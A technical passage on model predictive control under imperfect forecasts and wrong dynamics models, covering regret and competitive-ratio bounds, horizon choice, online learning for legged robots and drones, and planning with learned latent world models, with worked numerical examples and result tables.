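In linear-quadratic control, a little caution sacrifices little performance. Setting the confidence λ to 0.9 instead of 1 gives up only 1% of the cost reduction that exact forecasts could provide, and it removes 19% of the harm from bad forecasts. In the running example with exact forecasts, the competitive ratio rises from 1 at full confidence to 1.03 at λ = 0.9 and 1.65 at λ = 0.5. Learning λ adds a loss that, for a fixed window, grows no faster than √T over a run of T steps, so the average added loss per step shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer.

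These favourable terms come from the quadratic cost, which rises only slightly with small departures from the best action. In the ski-rental problem, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, without knowing how long the season will last. Suppose the forecast is for a long season, and the skier rents until the total rent reaches a share s of the purchase price, then buys. If the forecast is right, the skier pays (1 + s)b instead of b, a ratio of 1 + s. If the season ends right after the purchase, the skier has paid (1 + s)b when renting alone would have cost sb, a ratio of 1 + 1/s. With s = 0.1 the two ratios are 1.1 and 11, and with s = 0.5 they are 1.5 and 3. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) proves that no deterministic rule offers a better combination.

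*Timely Information Updating for Mobile Devices Without and With ML Advice* (2025) studies when a device should send its next update, given advice from a machine-learning model. Partly trusting the advice brings almost no improvement when the advice is good, so the best algorithm either follows it completely or ignores it.

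## The cost of planning with the wrong dynamics

A controller can ignore a doubtful disturbance forecast, but it needs A and B to plan at all, and an error in either changes how it responds to the state. If the true A in the running example is 1 but the controller assumes 1.1, its infinite-horizon feedback is u = −0.703x instead of −0.618x. The action is off by 0.85 at x = 10 and by 8.5 at x = 100, but correct at the target, whereas a wrong disturbance forecast shifts the action by the same amount in every state.

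Because the action error is proportional to the state, the excess cost is the same percentage of the optimum from every initial state.

| Assumed A | Feedback gain | True next state | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.734 x | 43.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.462 | 0.538 x | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.538 | 0.462 x | 1.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.618 | 0.382 x | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.703 | 0.297 x | 1.3% |
| 1.2 | 0.794 | 0.206 x | 5.2% |
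| 1.5 | 1.087 | −0.087 x | 35.8% |

Doubling the error in A from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the loss, because near the true value the gain is off by about 0.83 times the error in A, and the loss grows with the square of the gain error.

This system tolerates a wide range of errors, since any assumed A between 0 and 2.35 gives a stable controller. If the true A is 2 and the controller assumes 0.9, the gain is again 0.538, but the state grows by a factor of 2 − 0.538 = 1.46 at every step. From x = 10, the controller predicts a next state of 3.6 and gets 14.6. Replanning from 14.6, it predicts 5.3 and gets 21.4. Replanning doesn't help because each new plan starts from the correct state but uses the same wrong A. The controller would stabilise the system with A = 2 only if it assumed a value above √2 ≈ 1.41.

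### When the loss is quadratic

Mania, Tu and Recht proved in 2019 that the quadratic rule holds for linear-quadratic problems with any number of states. If the errors in A and B are at most ε, the infinite-horizon feedback for the estimated model has an average cost at most a constant times ε² above the optimum. The proof assumes that some linear feedback can stabilise the true system, that every deviation and every action has a cost, and that ε is below a threshold that depends on the system. Above that threshold, the bound is not guaranteed and the feedback may be unstable, as it is when the true A is 2. The regret bounds of Lin and colleagues require small errors in the dynamics for the same reason.

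Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2026), in *Suboptimality Analysis of Receding-Horizon Quadratic Control With Unknown Linear Systems*, extend this result to finite horizons and inexact terminal costs. Their constants are very conservative. In the running example, their formulas guarantee stability only for errors in A of up to about 0.0007, and their bound on the excess cost is some 27,000 times the actual excess cost. Shi and colleagues recommend using the bound for qualitative insight rather than as a practical estimate of the loss.

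### Why the best horizon is often one step or very long

The controller in this analysis uses the wrong model in two places. It works backwards from the terminal cost for N − 1 steps using the estimated A and B, then uses the same estimates to calculate the gain. The terminal cost may also be wrong, for example if it comes from a value function trained on data.

Suppose the terminal cost is off by e. Each backward step shrinks the existing error by some factor c below 1, and the wrong model adds a new error of at most m. After N − 1 steps, the total error is at most

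m/(1 − c) + c^(N−1) [e − m/(1 − c)].

If e is larger than m/(1 − c), the bracket is positive and each further step improves the bound. If e is smaller, each further step worsens the bound, so N = 1 is best. The controller should therefore plan far ahead when the model is good and the terminal cost is poor, and use the model as little as possible when the model is poor and the terminal cost is good.

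The running example shows both cases. The true A is 1, and the percentages are costs above the optimum.

| Assumed A | Terminal cost | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | No end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none | infinite | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0 |
| 0.9 | exact | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1.1 | exact | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | none | infinite | 6.5% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
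| 1.1 | none | infinite | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

If the controller assumes that A is 1.1, working backwards moves the cost multiplier towards 1.774, whatever its starting value. When the multiplier starts at the correct value, 1.618, each step moves it further away, so the best horizon is 1.

Without a terminal cost, the multiplier rises from 0 through 1, 1.605 and 1.746, passing the correct value. That is why N = 3 is best in the last row. Overestimating A partly cancels the effect of a short window, as in the earlier unstable system with an assumed factor of 2.5. The bound adds up the sizes of the errors without their signs, so it doesn't account for this cancellation. For controllers without a terminal cost, it always ranks the longest horizon best.

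Shi and colleagues tested the prediction on five random systems with ten states and two actions. For each system, they made five slightly wrong models and terminal costs, which gave 25 controllers. Most performed best either with N = 1 or with the longest horizons, even though the model errors were larger than the theorem allows. A few performed best at intermediate horizons, such as N = 2 or N = 3, but only by a small margin.

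Even where a long horizon is best, a moderate one is usually enough. The factor c in the bound improves once the plan is longer than the controllability index, the number of steps needed to reach any state. The index was 5 in these systems, and the performance of each of the 25 controllers barely changed once N was above 5. Shi and colleagues suggest the index, or one step more, as a first guess for the horizon.

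### A horizon that grows as the model improves

A controller can also estimate A and B from its own measurements, but it then has to vary its actions on purpose. Under the feedback u = −0.618x, the running example follows x(t+1) = 0.382x(t) apart from the noise. A system with A = 1.618 and B = 2 would behave the same way under this feedback, so no amount of such data could distinguish the two. Adding a small random term to each action makes it possible to tell them apart.

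Shi and colleagues apply their bound to an existing algorithm that learns the dynamics from data, replacing its infinite-horizon feedback with finite-horizon MPC. The algorithm divides time into periods, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each period, it fits a new model by least squares to data from the previous period, calculates a new gain and reduces the random noise it adds to the inputs. After t steps, the model error is of order t^(−1/4) with high probability. Because the loss is quadratic, the excess loss at step t is about t^(−1/2), which adds up to order √T over T steps.

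A fixed horizon adds a loss that learning cannot remove. The controller has no terminal cost, so its gain is slightly wrong even after it has identified the model perfectly. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

T μ^N + √T,

where μ is below 1. The first term grows in proportion to T. To avoid this, the loss from the short window has to shrink as fast as the loss from the model error. Setting μ^N equal to t^(−1/4) gives

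N = log t / (4 log(1/μ)),

and with this horizon the total regret is again of order √T, the best possible rate. A long horizon would do no harm from the start in this bound. The growing horizon saves computation while the model is too rough to justify more, although the saving is tiny here. On a laptop, the recursion took 3 microseconds for N = 3 and 18 for N = 15, and solving the infinite-horizon problem took 240. It would matter more with limits on the actions or nonlinear dynamics, where each plan requires an optimisation.

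This regret is measured against the best feedback controller for the true A and B. That controller also has no forecast of the random disturbances, so the regret doesn't measure how much such forecasts could reduce the control cost.

In simulations of a system with three states, Shi and colleagues compared a fixed horizon of 3 with one that grew as log t. Over 100 runs each, regret grew in proportion to time with the fixed horizon and like √T with the growing one. They modified the algorithm because the original's error estimates were so cautious that it would hardly ever have used its own model. The modified version has no proven guarantee. For simplicity, they also used the true system's optimal feedback as the initial controller, so the simulations show how regret grows but not how well the method starts without knowledge of the dynamics.

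### Wrong dynamics and limited actions

The backward Riccati recursion does not apply when the actions are constrained. Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems*, therefore use relaxed dynamic programming, which checks whether the planned cost falls by enough at each step. Their analysis assumes a controller with no terminal cost and a system with no disturbances.

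In the running example with an assumed A of 0.9, N = 3 and no limits, the planned cost is 1.473x². If the model were right, it would fall at each step by 0.993 times the cost of that step. But the true next state is 0.474x instead of the predicted 0.374x, so the planned cost falls by only 0.895 times the cost of the step. The short window accounts for 0.007 of the shortfall from 1, and the wrong model accounts for 0.098. Dividing 1.473 by 0.895 gives 1.647, which is exactly the coefficient of x² in the true cost for this example.

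In general, let η be the shortfall caused by the window and ξ the shortfall caused by the model error. If η + ξ is below 1, the controller stabilises the true system. The planned cost needs a correction because it comes from the wrong model and can be lower than the true optimum, as in this example. In this first paper, the correction includes a constant that does not shrink with the state, so the result is not a competitive ratio.

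Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, remove the constant and extend the analysis to nonlinear systems. They obtain

true cost ≤ (1 + β) / (1 − η − ξ) × optimal cost,

where β limits how far the planned costs under the two models can differ. The optimum belongs to a planner with the true model and an endless horizon. For linear systems with limited actions and errors in A and B, Liu and colleagues describe this as the first competitive-ratio bound for MPC.

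The result requires that the limits do not bind at the target and that there are no limits on the state. The target must also remain an equilibrium despite the model error, meaning that a system at rest there stays there without any action. This excludes a constant unmodelled force, such as an unknown load on a robot. Near the target, the error in the plan must shrink in proportion to the state, as it does in linear systems.

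A longer horizon reduces η but can increase ξ and β. How fast they grow depends on L, the largest factor by which the dynamics can stretch the difference between two states in one step. The model-error terms in the general bound grow in proportion to N when L is below 1, like N⁴ when L equals 1, and exponentially when L is above 1.

This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, whose bound levels off as the horizon grows. The running example supports their result for linear systems without limits, since it has L = 1, yet the loss from a wrong A settles at 1.3%. The results differ because the bounds for the constrained case track prediction errors through the uncontrolled dynamics and ignore the later actions in the plan, which would counteract those errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the bound conservative. Under strict limits, those later actions may be too restricted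 to correct the errors, so faster growth is at least possible in some constrained systems.

### Simulations of the joint bound

The linear paper tests the bound on an unstable system with two states and an action between −0.1 and 0.1. It uses 100 random wrong models for each size of error in A and B, from 0.001 to 0.01. With an error of 0.005, the bound was smallest at N = 7. The true cost hardly depended on the horizon. It was between 0.02% and 0.05% above the optimum of 0.20229 for horizons from 6 to 10, so the trade-off in the bound was too small to matter in this case.

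The nonlinear test used a two-state system built from the hyperbolic tangent, a function common in neural networks. The planner's model had a combined error of 0.001 to 0.01 in its three parameters, and the horizons ranged from 5 to 30. The bound held but was again far above the true cost. Liu and colleagues also report that the true cost depended much more on the direction of the parameter error than on the horizon, which a worst-case bound cannot explain.

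The direction of the model errors can matter. In the running example, a controller that assumes A = 1.1 and B = 1.27 has almost exactly the optimal gain, because the two errors cancel. If it assumes B = 0.73 instead, both errors are as large as before, but the cost is 6.8% above the optimum.

The nonlinear test is weak evidence for this effect, however. Its action is limited to 0.05, and each unit of action changes the state by at most 0.02. The controller can therefore move the state by no more than 0.001 per step, while the initial states are up to about 1.4 from the target. The controller has so little influence that the horizon could hardly have made a difference. The test also kept the controller's model fixed and varied the true system, so some of the variation in cost probably comes from systems that are harder to control even with perfect knowledge.

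### Learning the dynamics of a walking robot

*Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Zhou, Zhang and Tzoumas, 2025) applies online learning to a four-legged robot that carries an unknown load over uneven ground. The controller starts with an ordinary rigid-body model and learns only the residual dynamics, which are the forces and torques that this model leaves out. These forces and torques can depend on the robot's speed, its orientation and the forces from its legs.

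At each step the method does the following.

1. Plan 20 steps ahead, or 0.6 seconds, with the rigid-body model plus the current estimate of the residual, and apply the first action.
2. Observe the new state and calculate which residual force would explain it.
3. Compare that force with the estimate and correct the estimate by one gradient step.

The estimate is a weighted sum of 50 random Fourier features, which are wave-shaped functions with randomly chosen frequencies. Only the weights change during operation, which keeps each update fast enough for a controller that runs 200 times a second.

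The regret guarantee comes from earlier work by Zhou and Tzoumas. The comparator knows the residual dynamics in advance, and the regret is at most of order

T^(3/4) + √(T × the sum of squared errors that no choice of weights can remove).

The learning rule keeps the sum of squared estimation errors within order √T of what the best fixed weights would achieve. The proof assumes only that the cost changes at most in proportion to the errors, so its bound depends on the sum of the errors, which can reach order T^(3/4) when their squares sum to order √T. If the loss were quadratic in the errors, as in linear-quadratic problems, the same learning rule would give a bound of order √T.

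The guarantee also assumes that MPC is stable with every model the learner uses. This is a strong assumption, because the examples with a true A of 2 show that a plausible model can produce an unstable controller. The guarantee also requires that some choice of weights represents the residual, up to the errors in the second term.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, where a robot walked six metres under a constant downward force equal to the weight of up to 12 kg. They compared the learned residual with an uncorrected model and with L1-MPC, which estimates the current residual force and assumes it stays the same throughout the plan. The table gives average position errors in centimetres.

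| Ground and load | No correction | Constant force (L1-MPC) | Learned residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 4 kg | 6.07 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Flat, 8 kg | 11.87 | 4.61 | 4.30 |
| Flat, 12 kg | failed | 6.17 | 5.69 |
| 20° slope, 8 kg | 13.43 | 5.40 | 4.44 |
| 20° slope, 12 kg | failed | 8.73 | 8.44 |

On the slope with 8 kg, the learned residual reduced the error by 67% compared with the uncorrected model. The constant estimate reduced it by 60%, so most of the improvement came from having any correction. These tests favour the simpler method because a constant estimate suits a constant force. The learned residual's largest advantage over L1-MPC was 21%, on rough ground with a force that also had a horizontal component.

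In a second simulator, the robot carried a real payload over ground with varying friction, and it still failed when the friction changed while it was carrying 8 kg. In the first simulator, it failed on rough ground when carrying more than 4 kg. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden changes in where the feet land and to unexpected contacts.

### Learning a target's motion instead

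*Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* uses the same kind of learning for a drone that follows another drone. The pursuer knows its own dynamics and learns only how the target moves, so a wrong prediction acts like a wrong disturbance forecast and does not change the pursuer's feedback. The proof can therefore drop the assumption that the controller is stable with every learned model. It assumes instead that tracking errors stay bounded and that the actions and future costs change at most in proportion to the errors.

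The method trains several predictors at once, some quick to forget old data and some slower but more accurate. Each has a separate model for every step of the horizon, which avoids compounding errors. The controller picks a predictor at random, favouring those that have recently been accurate. Every predictor keeps a minimum probability of being picked, so the controller can return to it quickly when the target's behaviour changes.

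Regret is measured against an MPC controller that has the same horizon but knows the target's motion, so it excludes any loss from the short horizon. The expected regret is of order T^(3/4) if one predictor can represent the target's motion exactly. If the target switches between κ + 1 kinds of motion, the main term is multiplied by √(κ + 1).

Over six kinds of simulated target, the method's average tracking error was 0.195 metres. The best competing method averaged 0.269 metres, or 38% more, and a controller that knew the target's planned positions averaged 0.116 metres. On any single kind of target, the best competitor's error was only 3% to 24% higher, but different competitors were best on different targets. Much of the method's advantage therefore comes from adapting to different targets without new settings.

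The researchers repeated the comparison with two physical Crazyflie quadrotors, which are small enough to fly indoors. The target switched between smooth curves, sharp corners and random evasive moves, and the air from the pursuer's rotors disturbed its flight. The method again had the lowest average error in all three tests. In the evasive phases the target reacted to the pursuer, a case the regret bound does not cover.

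## Planning with learned neural network models

Unlike the walking robot, which learned only a correction to a rigid-body model, many machine-learning systems learn the whole model from data, often from camera images. They still run the MPC loop, but because the model is a neural network, no Riccati equation gives the best plan. The controller instead samples many action sequences, scores each one in the model and refines the best.

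Researchers call such a network a world model. It often has an encoder, which turns each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state, and a predictor, which calculates the next latent state from the current one and an action. If the goal is also an image, the cost of a plan can be the distance between its last predicted latent state and the goal's latent state.

### The cross-entropy method

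Most of these systems search with the cross-entropy method, which works as follows.

1. Give each action in the plan a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation.
2. Draw a few hundred action sequences from these distributions.
3. Run each sequence through the model and calculate its cost.
4. Keep the cheapest sequences, called the elites, and reset each mean and standard deviation to those of the elites.
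5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. The final means are the plan.

In the running example at x = 10, with a one-step window and the exact terminal cost, the best action is −6.18. To avoid random draws, suppose each round tests the mean and the values one and two standard deviations on either side of it, then uses the best two to set the new mean and standard deviation. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, the candidates are −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. The best two are −5 and −10, which cost 165.5 and 200, so the new mean is −7.5 and the new standard deviation is 2.5. The next five rounds give means of −6.25, −5.63, −5.94, −6.09 and −6.17.

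In a typical configuration, from *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), the planner draws 300 action sequences per round and keeps 30. Each plan has five actions, and the controller repeats each action for five environment steps, so a plan covers 25 steps.

The search needs no derivatives of the model, but it may miss the best plan. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, measured how often this matters for three published world models on a block-pushing task and two navigation tasks. Two of the models take actions in groups of five. In the block-pushing data, the actions within a group were similar, but the standard search drew all five independently, so they largely cancelled out. The average action of a group had a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the training data. When Yin and colleagues drew one action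 per group and repeated it, without changing the model, the cost function or the number of candidates, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. The search, not the model, therefore caused at least 55% of the original failures, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 38%.

### A learned value function as terminal cost

A short plan needs a terminal cost, but nobody can calculate the exact one for a neural network model. Many systems instead learn a value function, which estimates the total future cost or reward from each state. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds such an estimate to the discounted rewards within the plan. In one simulated task, a five-step horizon did much better than a one-step horizon, but a nine-step horizon eventually did no better than five steps.

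A network can learn these values from recorded steps. Training makes its output for each state match the cost of the next step plus its output for the state that follows. In the running example with u = −0.618x, a value of px² must satisfy

p = 1 + 0.618² + 0.382² p = 1.382 + 0.146p.

Repeated updates from p = 0 give 1.382, 1.584 and 1.613, approaching the exact terminal cost of 1.618. The updates use only observed states and costs, so they do not require knowledge of A or B.

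A learned value can also replace the distance to a goal image as the terminal cost, since that distance works poorly when the route involves a detour. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares the two in a navigation task with 25-step plans. When the goal was 100 steps away, the learned value raised the cross-entropy method's success rate from 13.3% to 73.0% with one world model, but lowered it from 52.0% to 49.3% with another.

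### Shorter horizons for less accurate models

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, argue that a planner should use a shorter horizon when it has estimated its model from little data. They study Markov decision processes and control the horizon through the discount factor. A planner with discount factor d gives most of its weight to rewards in roughly the next 1/(1 − d) steps.

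Let δ be the discount factor that defines the true objective, and let d be a smaller one that the planner uses. With n samples of each action in each state, and rewards between 0 and R, the loss is at most

R [1/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − d)] + [2R/(1 − d)²] √(log(2SAM/ε) / (2n)),

except with probability ε. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. M is the number of policies that could be optimal for the discount factor d under some transition probabilities.

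The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it shrinks as d grows. The second is the loss from using an estimated model, and it grows with d, partly because M does. With d = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so only one policy can be optimal if there are no ties. As d approaches 1, almost any policy is optimal for some transition probabilities. The planner then has more policies to choose from and is more likely to overfit, which means picking a policy that looks good only because of errors in the data.

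The bound shows the direction of the effect but is too loose for choosing a horizon. For δ = 0.99 and d = 0.9, its first term alone is 90R, while no policy can earn more than 100R.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the idea on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions each. On average, the best planning discount factor was well below the true 0.99 and rose with the amount of data. They found the same pattern in a tree search with an exact simulator, where sampled trajectories took the place of data and the best search depth grew as their number rose from 5,000 to 100,000. In the linear-quadratic problems of the previous section, by contrast, the loss from a wrong model levelled off as the horizon grew.

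In 2018, Chua and colleagues introduced PETS, which plans with an ensemble of neural networks. Each network predicts a distribution for the next state, and the planner averages a plan's reward over predictions from different networks. PETS used the cross-entropy method to search for plans, with horizons of 25 to 30 steps. With about an eighth of the data, it matched Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method that does not plan with a model, on a simulated running robot.

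TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang published in 2024, plans over a much shorter horizon in a latent space and adds a learned value at the end. With one set of settings, it outperformed earlier methods across 104 simulated control tasks. Its official horizon is three steps, according to *HaM-World* (2026). That paper also varied the horizon of its own planner, normally six steps, on four tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, reward on three of the four tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at six, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

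### Robots that plan in latent space

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), controls a robot arm from camera images in laboratories that do not appear in its training data. It plans one action at a time. Computing each action took 16 seconds with 800 candidate actions and ten rounds of refinement. A video-generating model took four minutes per action with 80 candidates.

Its successor, RoboJEPA (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), plans five steps ahead on a real robot arm and carries out two before planning again. RoboJEPA models range from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The next table gives the results of V-JEPA 2-AC and the largest RoboJEPA model.

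| System | Task | Horizon | Goal images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Grasp a cup | 1 | 1 | 65% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Grasp a box | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Pick and place a cup | 1 | 3 | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Pick and place a box | 1 | 3 | 65% |
| RoboJEPA | Grasp | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| RoboJEPA | Lift an object | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| RoboJEPA | Pick and place | 5 | 1 | 27% |

The pick-and-place results for V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA are not comparable. V-JEPA 2-AC received goal images of two intermediate stages as well as the final one, so it could succeed by moving closer to the current goal image at every step. RoboJEPA received only the final image and had to find the intermediate stages itself.

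In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) separated the effect of the horizon from that of the model, using 16 simulated manipulation tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. In one test, they replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. With five-step plans, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to 20 steps away. The learned model achieved 40% at 20 steps, so the short plan and its distance-based objective, rather than prediction errors, caused almost all of the failure at that distance.

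They also compared ways of using the learned model.

| Method | Five-step plans | Thirty-step plans |
|---|---|---|
| Planning without new observations | 23% | 36% |
| MPC | 30% | 52% |
| MPC with expert subgoals five steps ahead | 76% | not tested |

The 30-step plans took six times as much computation. When limited to the five-step planner's computation, MPC with 30-step plans still succeeded in 47% of episodes. Replanning helped most when the plan was long enough to reach the goal. The subgoals worked better than either change, but they came from an expert's solution of the same episode, which a robot normally does not have.

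Performance also depends on how the planner measures distance to the goal. Planning in latent space often works for pushing a block on a table or moving between two rooms, but fails on harder manipulation tasks, according to *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026). When the planner measured distance using only slowly changing features, the success rate for pressing a button rose from 0% to 28% with one world model and from 4% to 16% with another. The success rate for moving cubes did not improve.

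### Why optimisation seeks out a model's errors

A planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost. This may be a good plan or one whose cost the model has underestimated, and a wider search finds more of both.

Suppose one plan has a true cost of 8, which the model predicts exactly. All other candidates have a true cost of 10, and their predictions contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With ten such candidates, there is a 21% chance that at least one has a predicted cost below 8, which would lead the planner to choose a worse plan. With 300 candidates, the chance is 99.9%, even though the average prediction error is the same.

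Errors can be much larger for actions that are absent from the training data. In the running example, suppose the recorded actions all lie between −7 and 7 and the model predicts their effects exactly, so its average error on the recorded data is zero. Suppose also that it wrongly predicts that an action of +7.5 takes the state from 10 to zero. With the exact terminal cost, this action has a predicted cost of 156.3, lower than the true optimum of 161.8, so the planner chooses it. The state actually rises to 17.5, and the total cost is 651.8.

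Several design choices keep the search near actions like those in the training data. V-JEPA 2-AC limits each movement to about 13 cm. *DexLatentWorld* (2026), a system for robot hands and grippers, starts the cross-entropy method from a normal distribution fitted to training actions. The cross-entropy method returns the mean of its best-scoring samples, which is less extreme than a single sample that scored well by chance. Yin and colleagues found that repeating actions lowered success on the block-pushing task when the planner carried out a single sample. In that case, 35.4% of the planned five-step movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% under the cross-entropy method.

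A policy trained on demonstrations can also propose the candidates. When Alrasheed and colleagues used a world model to choose among eight such proposals, with expert subgoals as targets, success rose from 65% for the policy alone to 77%. On a subset of seven tasks, success peaked at 16 proposals.

### A loss of at most twice the largest gap

A general bound covers such mistakes. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, published in July 2026, relate the planner's loss to the gap between predicted and true plan costs. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan u, and let D̂(u) be its predicted cost. The planner chooses û, the plan with the lowest predicted cost, while u* has the lowest true cost. Let g be the largest difference between D and D̂ over all candidate plans. Then

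D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2g.

The proof takes three steps.

1. The true cost of the chosen plan is at most g above its predicted cost: D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g.
2. The planner chose û because no plan has a lower predicted cost, so D̂(û) ≤ D̂(u*).
3. The predicted cost of the best plan is at most g above its true cost: D̂(u*) ≤ D(u*) + g.

Together these give D(û) ≤ D(u*) + 2g. The factor of 2 cannot be reduced. If two plans have true costs of 8 and 12 and the model predicts 10 for both, then g = 2, and the planner may choose the plan with true cost 12, which is 4, or 2g, above the optimum.

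The argument goes back at least to the 2015 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which contains the same factor of two in a lemma that compares the values of policies under the true and estimated models.

The proof assumes that the search finds the lowest predicted cost. If it returns a plan with a predicted cost up to s above the minimum, step 2 gains an extra s and the bound becomes 2g + s. The results of Yin and colleagues suggest that s is often large enough to matter.

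A large gap may cause no loss. For example, a model that overestimates every plan's cost by 100 has g = 100 but still ranks the plans correctly. The bound also covers only cost over the window, so it leaves out the loss from planning over a short horizon.

You and colleagues state that only underestimates affect the loss, but their inequality also includes the error for the best plan. Suppose two plans have true costs of 8 and 10, and the model predicts 11 and 10. The planner chooses the second plan, whose true cost is 2 higher, although the model underestimated neither cost.

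### Whether prediction error determines success

As the action of +7.5 shows, a low average error on recorded data does not guarantee good control. You et al. make the stronger claim that this error is essentially uncorrelated with success in practice. They trained world models for a navigation task and a block-pushing task, with two training methods and three random seeds for each. The rank correlation between prediction error and success was 0.024, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed order) to 1 (the same order). A measure of accuracy on states that the planner's own actions reached had a correlation of 0.62 with success.

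These results are too few to support the claim. If the correlation covers the 12 models in this comparison, a 95% interval around 0.024 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.6. The prediction errors also varied little. For the three block-pushing models trained only on single-step predictions, errors ranged from 0.0089 to 0.0103, while success ranged from 78% to 92%. You et al. acknowledge that three seeds are not enough to establish the difference between the training methods. They also report that choosing models by accuracy on planner-reached states worked no better than choosing them by success.

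When models differ much more in quality, lower prediction error does go with higher success. Zholus and colleagues measured the error of RoboJEPA models over nine predicted steps on data outside the training set. As training compute increased, this error fell and success in simulated reaching tasks rose. On the real arm, grasping success rose from 30% for the smallest model to 67% for the largest.

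The link was weak at first in a task where the arm had to reach around an obstacle, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. Zholus and colleagues then extended the predictions used in the last phase of training from two steps to ten and raised the image resolution, after which reward rose consistently with compute. But better prediction is not enough if the plan is too short. In tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, a predictor 81 times larger had lower error but did not extend the distance over which five-step plans ranked actions reliably.

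Prediction error is useful for comparing models of very different quality, as long as the test resembles the predictions the planner needs, but it is a poor way to choose between models with nearly equal errors.

### Evidence in place of a regret bound

None of the earlier regret theorems applies to these systems as they stand. The table lists the assumptions that fail or remain unproven and the experiments that address the same concerns.

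| Assumption in the theorems | Situation in latent planning | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser finds the best plan | Random search can miss it | Yin and colleagues changed only the search |
| The effect of later data on the first action fades | Nobody has proved this for these models | Tests with different horizons |
| Model errors stay small near the controller's path | Training limits only the average error on recorded data | Alrasheed and colleagues substituted the simulator |
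| The cost has suitable curvature and measures the true objective | Latent distance may do neither | Tests with learned values and other distances |
| The controller knows the state | Cameras may not show all of it | Trials on real robots |

These experiments can locate a failure, but they cover only the tasks and conditions tested. The samples from real robots are also small. V-JEPA 2-AC grasped a cup in 65% of 20 trials (95% interval of 41% to 85%), and RoboJEPA succeeded at pick-and-place in 27% of 30 trials (95% interval of 12% to 46%).

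Success rates also don't measure regret, because a robot that takes twice as long as necessary to grasp a cup still succeeds. For most of these tasks, nobody knows the full-information optimum. Planning with the simulator is only a partial substitute, because the planner has a perfect model but the same short window. That planner failed in 59% of episodes with targets 20 steps away, so a learned model that matches it may still be far from optimal.
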